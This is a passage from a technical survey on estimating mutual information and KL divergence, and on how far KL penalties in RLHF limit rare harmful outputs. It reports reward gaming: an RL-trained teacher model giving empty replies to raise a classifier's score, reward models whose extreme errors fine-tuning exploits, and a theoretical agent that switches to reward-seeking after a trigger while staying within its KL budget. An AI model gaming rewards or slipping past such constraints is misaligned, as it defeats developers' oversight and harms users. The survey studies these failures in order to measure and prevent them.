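The tests used images from two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with x as the whole image and y as its top rows. No estimator passed all the tests. When y contained many rows, MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE gave about the same value for two independent images as for one, though the value should have doubled. The value from an estimator based on separate models of the distributions did almost exactly double, but that estimator failed the tests on independence and processing.

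In further tests with rotated, shifted and enlarged digits, InfoNCE's value for two images was the same as for one, to two decimal places. It also passed the processing test, with a ratio of 1.00. An estimator stuck at its maximum value would produce both results, so passing one of the tests means little by itself. An estimator that always returned half the true value would pass all three.

Song and Ermon conclude that methods that train representations by maximising these estimates may succeed for reasons other than mutual information. If so, a system can learn useful features even when the estimate it maximises is badly wrong, and a limit on estimating a divergence does not necessarily limit learning.

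### Estimating two entropies

The difference-of-entropies estimator that McAllester and Stratos proposed has no exponential average. It trains one model to predict x alone and another to predict x from y, then subtracts the second cross-entropy from the first. Apart from sampling error, the result is

true mutual information + KL divergence of x from the first model − average KL divergence of x given y from the second.

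A poor model of x alone makes the estimate too high, and a poor model of x given y makes it too low. If both models are equally poor, the errors cancel. The researcher cannot measure either error without knowing the true entropies.

McAllester and Stratos compared their difference-of-entropies estimator with the other estimators on 128-dimensional normal variables. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps with a batch size K of 128, so ln K is 4.85 nats.

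| True value (nats) | Donsker–Varadhan | NWJ | InfoNCE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.72 | 1.99 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 10.27 | 9.25 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 61.96 | 50.46 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

These results are best cases because McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator's settings to bring its final value as close as possible to the truth, which nobody could do with real data. They report that the Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ estimates were highly unstable. The best-performing estimator in the table was also built on the correct assumption of normal distributions, though using logistic distributions, an incorrect assumption, made almost no difference.

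For pairs of related news articles, the method estimated the mutual information at 83 nats (120 bits) after training on 68,348 pairs. A guaranteed lower bound from that many pairs could hardly exceed 27 nats. For shuffled pairs, which should share no information, the method gave −1.6 nats, so its errors can exceed a nat, though that is small compared with 83. The shuffled pairs do not test the 83-nat estimate, which would be too high if the model of single articles was much worse than the model that was also given a related one.

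Later versions use more flexible models. Ni and Lotz (2025), in *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, build both models from normalizing flows, networks that reversibly turn a complicated distribution into a simple one. Song and Ermon had already tried flows in a related estimator. When the true mutual information was 10 nats, that estimator's error was 0.17 nats on normally distributed data and 3.6 nats after they cubed y, which suggests that the choice of model matters a lot.

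### Estimating through noise

Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise from data. *MINDE* (2023) and later methods use them to measure mutual information. These methods add noise to x and train a network to remove it, both with and without access to y. Access to y improves the noise removal more when y reveals more about x.

*MMG* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses an exact form of this relation. At each signal-to-noise ratio, it subtracts the average squared error of the best reconstruction with y from that of the best reconstruction without y. Half of this difference, integrated over all signal-to-noise ratios, equals the mutual information. Because the calculation uses squared errors instead of exponentials, the batch size doesn't cap the estimate.

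In practice, the calculation has to stop at some low level of noise. Suppose x and y are normal variables, each with variance 1, that share 5 nats of mutual information. Stopping at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000 gives only 3.4 nats, while stopping at 100,000 gives 4.9. When y determines x almost exactly, some of the mutual information can be measured only at very low noise.

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) analyses the errors of MINDE, which estimates mutual information using a diffusion model. The model learns the score, the direction in which the data become more probable at each noise level. The paper proves that, if the score changes smoothly, the number of samples needed grows linearly with the number of dimensions of x and more slowly than linearly with the mutual information.

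The favourable rate assumes that the scores are smooth, but for a pair of normal variables with mutual information I, the steepness of the score given y grows roughly as e^(2I) when the noise is very low. At 5 nats, e^(2I) is about 22,000. The rate therefore applies when the information is spread thinly over many components, but not when one component contributes a lot of it. The estimate is also not guaranteed to be a lower bound, because errors in the learned scores can make it too high or too low.

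### High-dimensional data with a simple structure

Most of these experiments gave the estimators new data at every training step. Song and Ermon used 256,000 new pairs for each true value of mutual information. Poole and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes unlimited data and ignores overfitting, in which a critic memorises its training pairs.

Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman studied small samples in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025). They generated ten hidden variables for x and ten for y, with 4 bits (2.8 nats) of mutual information between the two sets, and used fixed random networks to turn each set into 500 observed numbers. Their procedure recovered nearly the correct value from only 256 pairs.

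The procedure stops training when the critic does best on held-out pairs, and takes the estimate from the training pairs at that point. It then repeats the calculation on smaller parts of the data, from halves down to tenths, to see how the estimate depends on sample size. If the trend is close to a straight line, the procedure extrapolates it to unlimited data and gives an error margin; otherwise, it reports a failure.

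The result depends on there being only ten hidden variables. When Abdelaleem and colleagues spread the same 4 bits over 100 or 500 hidden variables, the estimates stayed well below the true value even with about 100,000 pairs. Each hidden pair carried only 0.04 or 0.008 bits instead of 0.4, so its dependence was much harder to distinguish from chance. In a simplified model with normal variables, they find that the sample size needed even to detect a dependence grows roughly with the square of the number of hidden variables.

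This success is consistent with the ln N theorems, since 2.8 nats (4 bits) is below ln 256, or 5.5 nats. The simple structure removed the difficulty of having 500 dimensions, but not that of estimating a high mutual information. When the true value was doubled to 8 bits, InfoNCE levelled off near 7 bits, the ceiling for its batches of 128, and SMILE overshot by more as the sample grew. A version of SMILE that adds noise to the critic's internal codes to discourage memorising remained accurate.

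Another experiment used pairs of noisy CIFAR-10 photographs, with each pair showing the same kind of object. Estimates from a network trained from scratch were still rising at around 100,000 pairs. With a network already trained to recognise images, the estimates settled quickly at about 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.3 bits for ten classes. The earlier training had used far more data, so it reduced only the amount needed for the new task, not the total.

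Abdelaleem and colleagues caution that even when the trend is straight, the estimate can be wrong if the critic is too simple or its training is unstable. As with the theorems on learning, a small sample is enough only if the learner can exploit the data's structure.

### No best estimator

Foresti and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, covering MINE, NWJ, InfoNCE, two versions of MINDE and two older nearest-neighbour methods. They used simple data with one to three dimensions and true mutual information up to 10 nats. Every estimator's output levelled off when the true value was high. The nearest-neighbour methods, which need no training, were more accurate than the critic-based ones.

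On data with 64 dimensions and 128 nats of mutual information, the better version of MINDE estimated about 100 nats from 100,000 samples, far more than any guaranteed lower bound could reach. Rescaling each variable to a uniform distribution leaves the mutual information unchanged, but it lowered the estimate to about 50 nats.

They also constructed image pairs with known mutual information by matching the images by either class or brightness. For some tests, a network first compressed each image to 16 or 512 numbers.

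| Images and what the pair shares | True value (nats) | Error of MINE | Error of the better MINDE | Error of KSG (nearest neighbours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 5.0 | 2.30 | 0.93 | too slow to finish |
| MNIST, class | 2.3 | 0.40 | 0.51 | too slow to finish |
| CIFAR-10 as 16 numbers, class | 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| CIFAR-10 as 512 numbers, class | 2.3 | 0.02 | unstable | too slow to finish |

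MINE was nearly exact on the compressed photographs but failed completely on the originals. Compression discards most of what the images do not share, which MINE's critic apparently could not learn to ignore. MINDE did better at 5 nats because it has no exponential average, but it has to model every detail of x, including those unrelated to y.

Some errors would remain even with a perfect method. For two normal variables with correlation ρ, the mutual information is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which is 6.56 nats at ρ = 0.999999 and infinite at ρ = 1. The two correlations differ by one in a million, about ten times the precision of the number format neural networks commonly use, so Foresti and colleagues suggest that rounding explains part of the levelling off.

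Rare events cause another kind of error. One of the tests uses a channel that usually transmits the same "failure" symbol. Suppose it does so 99% of the time and otherwise transmits one of a million equally likely messages. The mutual information between its input and output is 0.19 nats, and 95% of it comes from the 1% of cases with a real message. A sample of 100 contains no such case 37% of the time, and the estimate is then 0.01 nats, even if the critic gives the exact density ratio. In the experiments, the estimators tended not to learn the highly variable parts of such distributions, which biased their estimates.

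### The reach of synthetic benchmarks

A benchmark with a known answer can prove that an estimator fails and can often isolate the reason. Researchers can test the formula separately by giving the estimator a perfect critic. They can also cube a variable or change its scale to test whether the estimator's accuracy depends on the shape of the data, and vary the number of hidden variables to test whether it depends on the structure.

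Success is harder to interpret, because normal variables make the problem unusually easy. Their mutual information depends only on correlations, which a researcher can estimate without a neural network. Pairing images by class gives more realistic data, but an estimator can succeed by recognising the class alone. And the true mutual information is known only if the classes are perfectly distinct, and those in CIFAR-10 are not quite.

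No benchmark can show that the data in a new application lack an important rare component. For example, an estimator that fits normal curves might pass every test on data from the earlier pair of normal distributions, with means of 4 and 0. If one draw in a thousand from Q in the new application comes from P, the true divergence is below 6 nats instead of 8. But 90% of samples of 100 draws from Q would contain none of those cases, and the estimator would still give about 8 nats on those samples.

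## Estimating and limiting KL divergence when training language models

The estimators in those experiments had only samples. A developer who fine-tunes a language model can also compute the density ratio of any text exactly, because the trained model P and the reference model Q both output probabilities. Each model gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Developers can't average over all possible texts, so they estimate the average from a sample of the trained model's outputs.

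KL(P||Q) is also easier to estimate by sampling than the averages in the previous section. It is the average of ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over texts y drawn from P, so estimating it doesn't require averaging density ratios under Q, whose variance can grow exponentially with the divergence. Rare texts also contribute little to KL(P||Q). If the trained model writes a text once in a million outputs, that text adds only about 0.001 nats to the divergence, even if Q gives it a probability of e^(−1,000).

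### Three estimators

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer trains a reward model to predict which replies people prefer. The developer then trains the language model to maximize the reward minus a penalty, which is β times the model's KL divergence from the reference model. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers also watch the divergence during training, because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model.

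The plain Monte Carlo estimator averages ln(P(y)/Q(y)) over texts sampled from the trained model, P. It is right on average, but a single estimate can be negative, although the true divergence never is. Schulman's *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020) describes an alternative that adds Q(y)/P(y) − 1 to each term. The added quantity averages zero, because Q's probabilities add up to one, and it makes every term at least zero.

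In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) average over all possible next tokens instead of using only the sampled one. At each position in a sampled text, they compute the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, then add up the results. This is Rao–Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its average given part of the sample and never increases the variance. The method adds little computation because both models already compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

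For example, suppose each model writes by tossing a coin, and stops after getting heads or after two tosses. The trained model's coin is fair, and the reference model's lands tails 1% of the time. Each toss adds 1.61 nats to the divergence, and the trained model makes 1.5 tosses on average, so the total divergence is 2.42 nats.

| Text and its probability under the trained model | Plain estimate (nats) | Schulman's estimate (nats) | Rao–Blackwellized estimate (nats) |
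|---|---|---|---|
| Heads (1/2) | −0.68 | 0.30 | 1.61 |
| Tails, heads (1/4) | 3.23 | 2.27 | 3.23 |
| Tails, tails (1/4) | 7.82 | 6.82 | 3.23 |
| Average | 2.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
| Standard deviation | 3.50 | 2.67 | 0.81 |

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on GPT-2, a small language model, which they had fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. They sampled 4,000 continuations of each of 512 prompts. With one continuation per prompt, the plain estimator averaged 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The Rao–Blackwellized version had the same average and a standard deviation of 0.11, so it needs about half as many samples for the same precision. Schulman's estimator did much worse, with an average of 6.28 nats and a standard deviation of 2.54.

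Schulman's version fails when fine-tuning has made a common text very rare. Suppose the reference coin is fair and the trained one lands tails once in a million tosses. The divergence for one toss is 0.69 nats, and the plain estimator gives this value from a sample of only heads. Schulman's gives 0.19 nats from the same sample, because half of the average of Q/P comes from tails, which the sample lacks. A sample of 100,000 tosses will contain no tails 90% of the time, and a single tail adds 5 nats to the estimate. In the film-review experiment, the reference model often wrote negative reviews and the fine-tuned one almost never did. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, but missing such reviews would lower it too.

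They also used the plain and Rao–Blackwellized estimators during RLHF. Over five runs with each, rewards and divergences varied widely under the plain estimator but were consistent under the Rao–Blackwellized one. They then trained 18 models with each estimator, using different penalty weights, and selected those for which no other model had both a higher reward and a lower divergence. Of these, 76% were trained with the Rao–Blackwellized estimator.

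### Biased gradients

Training also needs the gradient of the penalty, which shows how to change the model's weights to reduce it. Changing the weights affects both the estimate for each text and how often the model writes that text. Standard software accounts only for the first effect if a developer adds the estimate to the loss, and only for the second if they subtract it from the reward. An estimator that is right on average can therefore still lead training to change the weights in the wrong direction.

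In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) worked out the gradients for the plain estimator and Schulman's in both positions. They also trained two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, on mathematics problems using several penalty weights.

| Estimator and position | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, in the reward | correct | stable |
| Plain, in the loss | zero | unstable in several runs |
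| Schulman's, in the reward | wrong | partial or complete collapse |
| Schulman's, in the loss | wrong | stable |

If the plain estimator is put in the loss, the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise. Putting Schulman's estimator in the loss, as the popular training algorithm GRPO does, penalises the divergence in the other direction, token by token. That may explain why training was stable, but the models trained with the correct gradient performed better. For the seven-billion-parameter model at the lowest penalty weight, the relative improvement averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike the training problems. The other model improved more on mathematics than on science.

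Large training runs often use texts from a slightly older version of the model, which makes all four gradients biased. Shah and colleagues found that the two stable arrangements still worked in such runs and could steady training that was unstable without a penalty. Some developers leave the penalty out. Hu (2025), in *A Brief Analysis of KL Approximation Methods*, gives DAPO as an example of a method without it.

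### How much harm a KL budget allows

Developers can largely solve these accuracy and stability problems with better estimators and correct code. But even if a developer knew the divergence exactly and kept it below a budget of B nats, a harm could still become far more common than it was in the reference model.

Let A be a set of harmful outputs, with total probability q under the reference model and a under the trained model. Sorting all outputs into "in A" and "not in A" discards information, so it can't increase the divergence. Hence

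a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q)) ≤ B.

The terms that involve only a, namely a ln a + (1 − a) ln(1 − a), are minus the entropy of a coin, so they are at least −ln 2. The term −(1 − a) ln(1 − q) is never negative. What remains is a ln(1/q) ≤ B + ln 2, or

a ≤ (B + ln 2)/ln(1/q).

With B = 1 nat and q equal to one in a billion, this gives 8%. Solving the first inequality exactly gives 5.9%, so the harm could become up to 59 million times as common. A trained model can reach this exact limit by scaling up the probability of every output in A by the same factor and scaling down the rest.

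| KL budget (nats) | Highest harm rate if q is one in a million | If q is one in a billion | If q is one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% | 39% |

Making the harm a million times rarer in the reference model only about halves the highest rate possible in the trained model, because the limit depends on the logarithm of q, the harm's rate in the reference model. To keep a harm that occurs once in a billion outputs of the reference model below one in a million in the trained model, the KL budget would have to be about 0.000006 nats, roughly a millionth of the divergence in the film-review experiment.

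These are worst cases. Fine-tuning usually doesn't push the model to use the whole budget on one harmful output, and it may well make the harm rarer. But the budget gives little protection if the reward happens to favour the harm. When the budget is an average over prompts, the model can also concentrate its changes on a few of them. In the earlier example, model B's full compliance on the critical inputs required only 0.00002 nats.

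### Selecting the best of n

Another way to raise the reward is to draw n outputs from the reference model and return the one with the highest reward. Researchers had commonly assumed that the divergence of this best-of-n method was ln n − (n − 1)/n. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) shows that this formula is only an upper limit. For example, if the reference model has just two equally likely outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large n is.

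For n = 1,000 the limit is 5.9 nats. A KL budget of that size would allow the probability of a harm to rise from one in a billion to about 32%, but best-of-1,000 can raise it to at most one in a million. The method can return a harmful output only if at least one of the 1,000 draws is harmful, and the chance of that is at most 1,000 times the original probability of harm. Beirami and colleagues' formula for the method's output distribution implies the same limit for every individual output, so no density ratio exceeds n.

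The two limits differ so much because KL divergence restricts only the average logarithm of the density ratio, so a few outputs can have a ratio in the tens of millions if the others have a ratio near one. Best-of-n sampling restricts the ratio itself, even if the reward model gives harmful outputs the highest score.

### Reference models that imitate people

The calculation for a KL budget assumes the harm is rare in the reference model. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) considers a reference model that imitates people who would never do the harmful thing. Suppose the imitation does it one time in a thousand because its training data can't rule it out, and the trained model matches the imitation exactly. The trained model's divergence from the imitation is zero, and the people's divergence from the imitation is only 0.001 nats, but the trained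 model's divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes does something they never do.

Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computer program that could describe how the people behave, and gives more weight to shorter programs. Any such program can be altered by adding an instruction to switch to seeking the highest reward if a certain event occurs. Until the event occurs, the original and altered programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. If the instruction takes Δ extra bits, the imitator must give the altered programs at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the originals. The KL divergence between an agent that makes the switch and the imitator is then at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, over the agent's whole lifetime. For a 100-bit instruction, this limit is 69 nats.

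The argument resembles the proofs of the ln N ceiling and the PAC lower bound, which also rely on an alternative that the data can't exclude. More data helps very little. As data accumulates, some simple events happen for the first time, so the simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of its description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

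No one can build the idealised imitator, so they also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a student, and another played a teacher that learned to make the student's replies as positive as possible, as scored by a small classifier. The original Mixtral was the teacher's reference model, and the teacher's design guaranteed that its total divergence from that model over a 256-token conversation stayed at or below a set limit of 10 or 20 nats.

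When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few replies, because further empty replies are likely once the pattern is established. With 10 nats, the teacher did this only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of pairs and above the 10-nat teacher's in 85%.

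A policy with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference model can be one that the reference model would follow about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the divergence from real teachers was probably larger than the divergence from Mixtral. They also found that, under the same limit on total divergence, longer conversations had at least as high a share of empty replies as shorter ones. They therefore advise developers to track the total divergence, because the average per token falls as conversations get longer even if behaviour is no better.

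The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that training can push a model into a simple pattern that its reference model doesn't rule out, in this case silence, which is bad teaching but far from catastrophic. It doesn't show that the highest-reward behaviour is generally simple, which the theorem requires for an agent to reach that behaviour with only a small KL divergence from the reference model.

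They propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If the set includes the true model, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the people do. A KL budget relative to the imitator is then at least as strict as the same budget relative to the people, and an action the people would never take stays impossible. The imitator's probabilities may add up to less than one, and the system asks for help with the remaining probability, much like the system of Plaut and colleagues.

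Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large language model. Several separately trained models might approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. The remedy also doesn't make the KL budget any stricter. If the people being imitated would do something once in a billion times, a budget of one nat can still allow the model to do it 5.9% of the time.

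They reject total variation as a replacement because a limit of 0.01 lets a model move 1% of its probability to any output, including one that the reference model would never produce. A finite limit on KL divergence at least rules out outputs that the reference model would never produce.

### Rewards with extreme errors

If the reward model greatly overrates some rare outputs, training can raise the average reward by using the allowed KL divergence to make those outputs more likely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as the true value of an output plus an error. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average reward with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

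Suppose this probability is 1/t³ for large t. A trained model could produce rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs, which raises its average reward by at least 10. Such rewards have a probability of 10^(−18) under the reference model, so the density ratio is 10^13 and the KL divergence is about 0.00001 × ln(10^13), or 0.0003 nats. Producing rewards above a billion once in 100 million outputs raises the average by at least the same amount, with about one seven-hundredth of the KL divergence. If the probability instead fell as e^(−t), the first change would result in a KL divergence of about 10 nats, and using even higher rewards would not reduce it.

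If the extreme rewards come from errors, the outputs may be no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that the best trained model can reach any true value as the penalty weakens, provided that the errors and the true value are independent, both are light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit.

They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts from a chat model. Most results looked light-tailed, although one model's rewards for random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards, and the best they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Its probability under the chat model was about e^(−1,340), so using it in 1% of outputs would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only 0.02.

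So these reward models did not show the predicted failure, though a search can cover only a tiny part of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in 2023 that too much training against a reward model lowers the true quality of outputs. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors depend on the true value, which violates the assumption behind their favourable result. They conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked so far. Capping the reward would prevent the heavy-tailed failure, but it can distort the goal. For example, a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid very large losses.

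### Chi-squared penalties

A stronger penalty could do more to discourage large density ratios. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the chi-squared divergence, which apart from constants is the average density ratio under the trained model. A ratio of a million counts as a million in this average, but as its natural logarithm, 13.8, in KL divergence.

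If rewards range from 0 to R, the best model under a KL penalty with weight β can have density ratios up to about e^(R/β). When Huang and colleagues add a chi-squared penalty of the same weight, the largest ratio is on the order of 1 + R/β. Suppose R = 1, β = 0.05, and the reward model gives a one-in-a-billion harm a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The harm rate is 33% with the KL penalty alone and about 18 in a billion with both penalties.

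The chi-squared divergence also limits how much worse a reward model can become after training. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average size of its error on the trained model's outputs is at most the square root of the product of the average density ratio and the mean squared error on the reference model's outputs. If the average ratio is 4 and the mean squared error is 0.01, the average error is at most 0.2. No such formula holds for KL divergence, because it can be small even when some ratios are enormous.

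Huang and colleagues build the penalty into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies without a separate reward model. Their method replaces the logarithm of the density ratio in DPO with the ratio plus its logarithm. They prove that the trained model is nearly as good as any model that the data covers well. The proof assumes that the network can represent the best model under the combined penalty, that rewards are bounded, and that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the odds of preferring one reply depend on the difference in reward. The guarantee worsens exponentially as the range of rewards grows.

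The method doesn't require estimating the chi-squared divergence, and estimates of it from samples can be far too low. If the trained model writes some text once in 100,000 outputs and the reference model writes it once in 10^15, that text alone adds 100,000 to the average ratio, but 90% of the time, 10,000 samples from the trained model will not include it. The text adds only 0.0002 nats to the KL divergence. KL divergence is easy to estimate because rare outputs affect it so little, but this also makes it a weak limit on harm. The best weight β for the combined penalty depends on unknown quantities, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose it from data. They give a default that works for all comparisons but has a somewhat weaker guarantee.

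### Coverage

Coverage at N, the measure that Block and Shetty used for importance sampling, is the probability that the density ratio is at least N. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) use it to explain why some language models improve more than others after further training. They compare a model with the distribution of its training data and show that the model's coverage determines whether best-of-N selection will find a good answer. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large N, coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did.

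They also prove that coverage at N is at most KL/ln(N/e). With a divergence of one nat and N equal to a million, the bound allows up to 7.8% of outputs to have a density ratio of a million or more, which again shows how little we can learn about large ratios from KL divergence.

Coverage is easier to learn than KL divergence because it ignores how large a ratio is once it passes N. Suppose one answer in a million is of a rare kind and the training data contains no example. A model that copies the observed frequencies then has an infinite KL divergence from the distribution that produced the data, but its coverage at any N above 1 is only about one in a million, the probability of the missing answers. That is a sensible way to measure error for general capability, but it gives no reassurance to a developer who cares specifically about the rare kind of answer.

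For limiting harm, the relevant coverage is that of the trained model's outputs by the reference model. Harmful outputs with a ratio below N have a total probability of at most Nq under the trained model, and the others can't exceed the coverage at N, so

a ≤ Nq + coverage at N.

Chen and colleagues point out that coverage is usually impossible to estimate, because nobody knows the probabilities of the process that produced the training data. In fine-tuning, though, the developer can compute both probabilities and count how often their ratio reaches N. If three million outputs all have ratios below 1,000, the rule of three limits the coverage at 1,000 to at most one in a million, with 95% confidence. If the reference model produces a harm at a rate of one in a billion, the trained model then produces it at a rate of at most two in a million on the same distribution of prompts.

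This check takes as many samples as a direct test for a one-in-a-million harm, but it needs no judge to recognise the harm, and it applies to every kind of harm that was rare enough in the reference model. However, harmless changes in style also produce large ratios. In the film-review experiment, the average log ratio of 6.76 nats corresponds to a ratio of about 860, so many ordinary positive reviews probably exceeded 1,000 and the model would have failed.

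The check also depends on q, the harm rate of the reference model. A developer can't calculate q from the two models' probabilities without being able to list the harmful outputs. By the rule of three, the developer would need three billion random outputs with no harmful ones to show that q is below one in a billion. The harm rate also depends on the prompts. If an attacker finds a wording that usually gets a harmful reply from the reference model, a trained model that stays close to the reference model will usually give one too.

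## Experiments on measuring rare harmful outputs of language models

Testing for a one-in-a-billion harm by random sampling takes billions of outputs, but since 2024 researchers have tested ways to estimate very small probabilities from thousands or tens of thousands of model calls. Each method uses a substitute for the missing samples, such as a search for failures or a formula for the tail of a distribution, and its accuracy depends on that substitute.

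### Rare inputs and rare replies

A harm rate of one in a million can describe two different models. One always gives a harmful reply to one input in a million and never to any other. The other gives a harmful reply to any input once in a million attempts. A tester can expose the first model by finding an input that produces a harmful reply, but gains nothing by repeating one that doesn't. To expose the second, the tester can use any input but needs a great many replies.

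Most models fall between these extremes. The software that runs a language model usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so the same request can get many different replies. Each request then has its own probability of a harmful reply, and the harm rate is the average of these probabilities over the requests the model receives. With greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so a request always gets the same reply. Harmful replies are then rare only if the requests that cause them are rare.

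### Searching for rare inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) studied rare inputs under greedy decoding in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They gave three small transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models), with one, two and four layers, random strings from eight simple distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or English words in random order. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 target tokens and asked how often the model would choose each one as the next token. They found the true frequencies, which lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000, by running the model on about 4.3 billion strings. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero.

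Importance sampling replaces the missing samples with a proposal distribution under which the target token is more common. Both of Wu and Hilton's versions use a proposal of the form

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(s(x)/T),

where p is the original distribution, s(x) measures how strongly the input x favours the target, and T sets how far the proposal may move from p. This q maximises the average of s minus T times KL(q||p), so it is also the best policy under a KL penalty when s is the reward. One version adjusts the probability of each token in the string separately. The other takes a random walk through whole strings, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations that matter, such as a target that wins only when the last two tokens match. If the search finds no string that produces the target, the estimate is zero.

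Their other approach replaces the missing samples with a model of activations, the numbers a network computes internally. They record the activations just before the network scores the possible tokens, and split each set into the component along a direction that favours the target and the remainder. Pairing every component with every remainder turns 65,536 real cases into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

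Suppose the target wins only if both parts of a string are unusually favourable, and each part is favourable in one string in 1,000. Among 65,536 strings, about 66 have a favourable first part and about 66 have a favourable second part, but if the parts are independent, there is only a 6% chance that any string has both. Recombining every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 66 × 66, or one in a million, are favourable in both parts. This estimate is correct under independence, but without it the true probability could be anywhere from zero, if the favourable parts never occur together, to one in 1,000, if they always do.

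Both importance samplers beat recombination, which beat a simpler method that fits a normal curve to the target's margin over the other tokens. That simpler method was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The importance sampler that adjusts tokens separately did better on the smaller models, and the one that uses a random walk did better on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

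The task is far from a realistic safety test. The strings have no grammar, and a developer who feared a single dangerous token could just block it. Wu and Hilton point out that the same definitions can cover more complex behaviour if another model judges the output, for instance by checking code for bugs. They did not test this.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. It needs a score that rises as the event gets closer. In Wu and Hilton's task, the score s can be the target token's margin over its strongest competitor, so that the target wins when s reaches zero. Then, for example,

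P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ −6) × P(s ≥ −3 | s ≥ −6) × P(s ≥ 0 | s ≥ −3).

The method starts with, say, 1,000 random cases and sets the first level at the score that a tenth of them reach. It discards the rest, copies the survivors until there are 1,000 again, and moves each copy by small random steps that may not take it back below the level. Then it sets the next level in the same way. Suppose that after six levels, 400 of the 1,000 cases have a score of at least zero. The estimate is

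0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.0000004,

or four in ten million, from 7,000 cases. If the cases at each level were independent, the standard error would be about 24% of the estimate, and passive sampling would need about 45 million cases to match it. In practice the copies resemble one another, so the error is larger.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply splitting to activations instead of text. They fit a distribution to the final activations that ordinary strings produce, and the random steps follow this distribution. The method therefore depends on both a score and a model of activations. In tuning runs, the median loss was about five times as high with a normal distribution as with one that has heavier tails.

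They tested the method on Wu and Hilton's benchmark and found that its ranking depends on how heavily the scoring penalizes underestimates. Wu and Hilton had scored estimates by the Itakura–Saito loss, r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimate. This loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate, while the squared error of the logarithm is 5.3 for both.

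Suppose one method's estimates are ten times too low for half the tokens and ten times too high for the other half, while another method's are always 20 times too high. The first method has the lower squared log error (5.3 against 9.0), but the second has the lower Itakura–Saito loss (2.0 against 4.1), which penalizes underestimates more heavily. The ranking on the benchmark also depended on the loss. Splitting was closer to the truth on average and had lower squared log error than recombination at all three model sizes. Recombination tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, and it did better when underestimates were penalized much more. Parulekar and Liu conclude that an auditor checking for catastrophic failures may prefer the method that errs on the high side, while a developer who has to investigate every alarm may prefer splitting.

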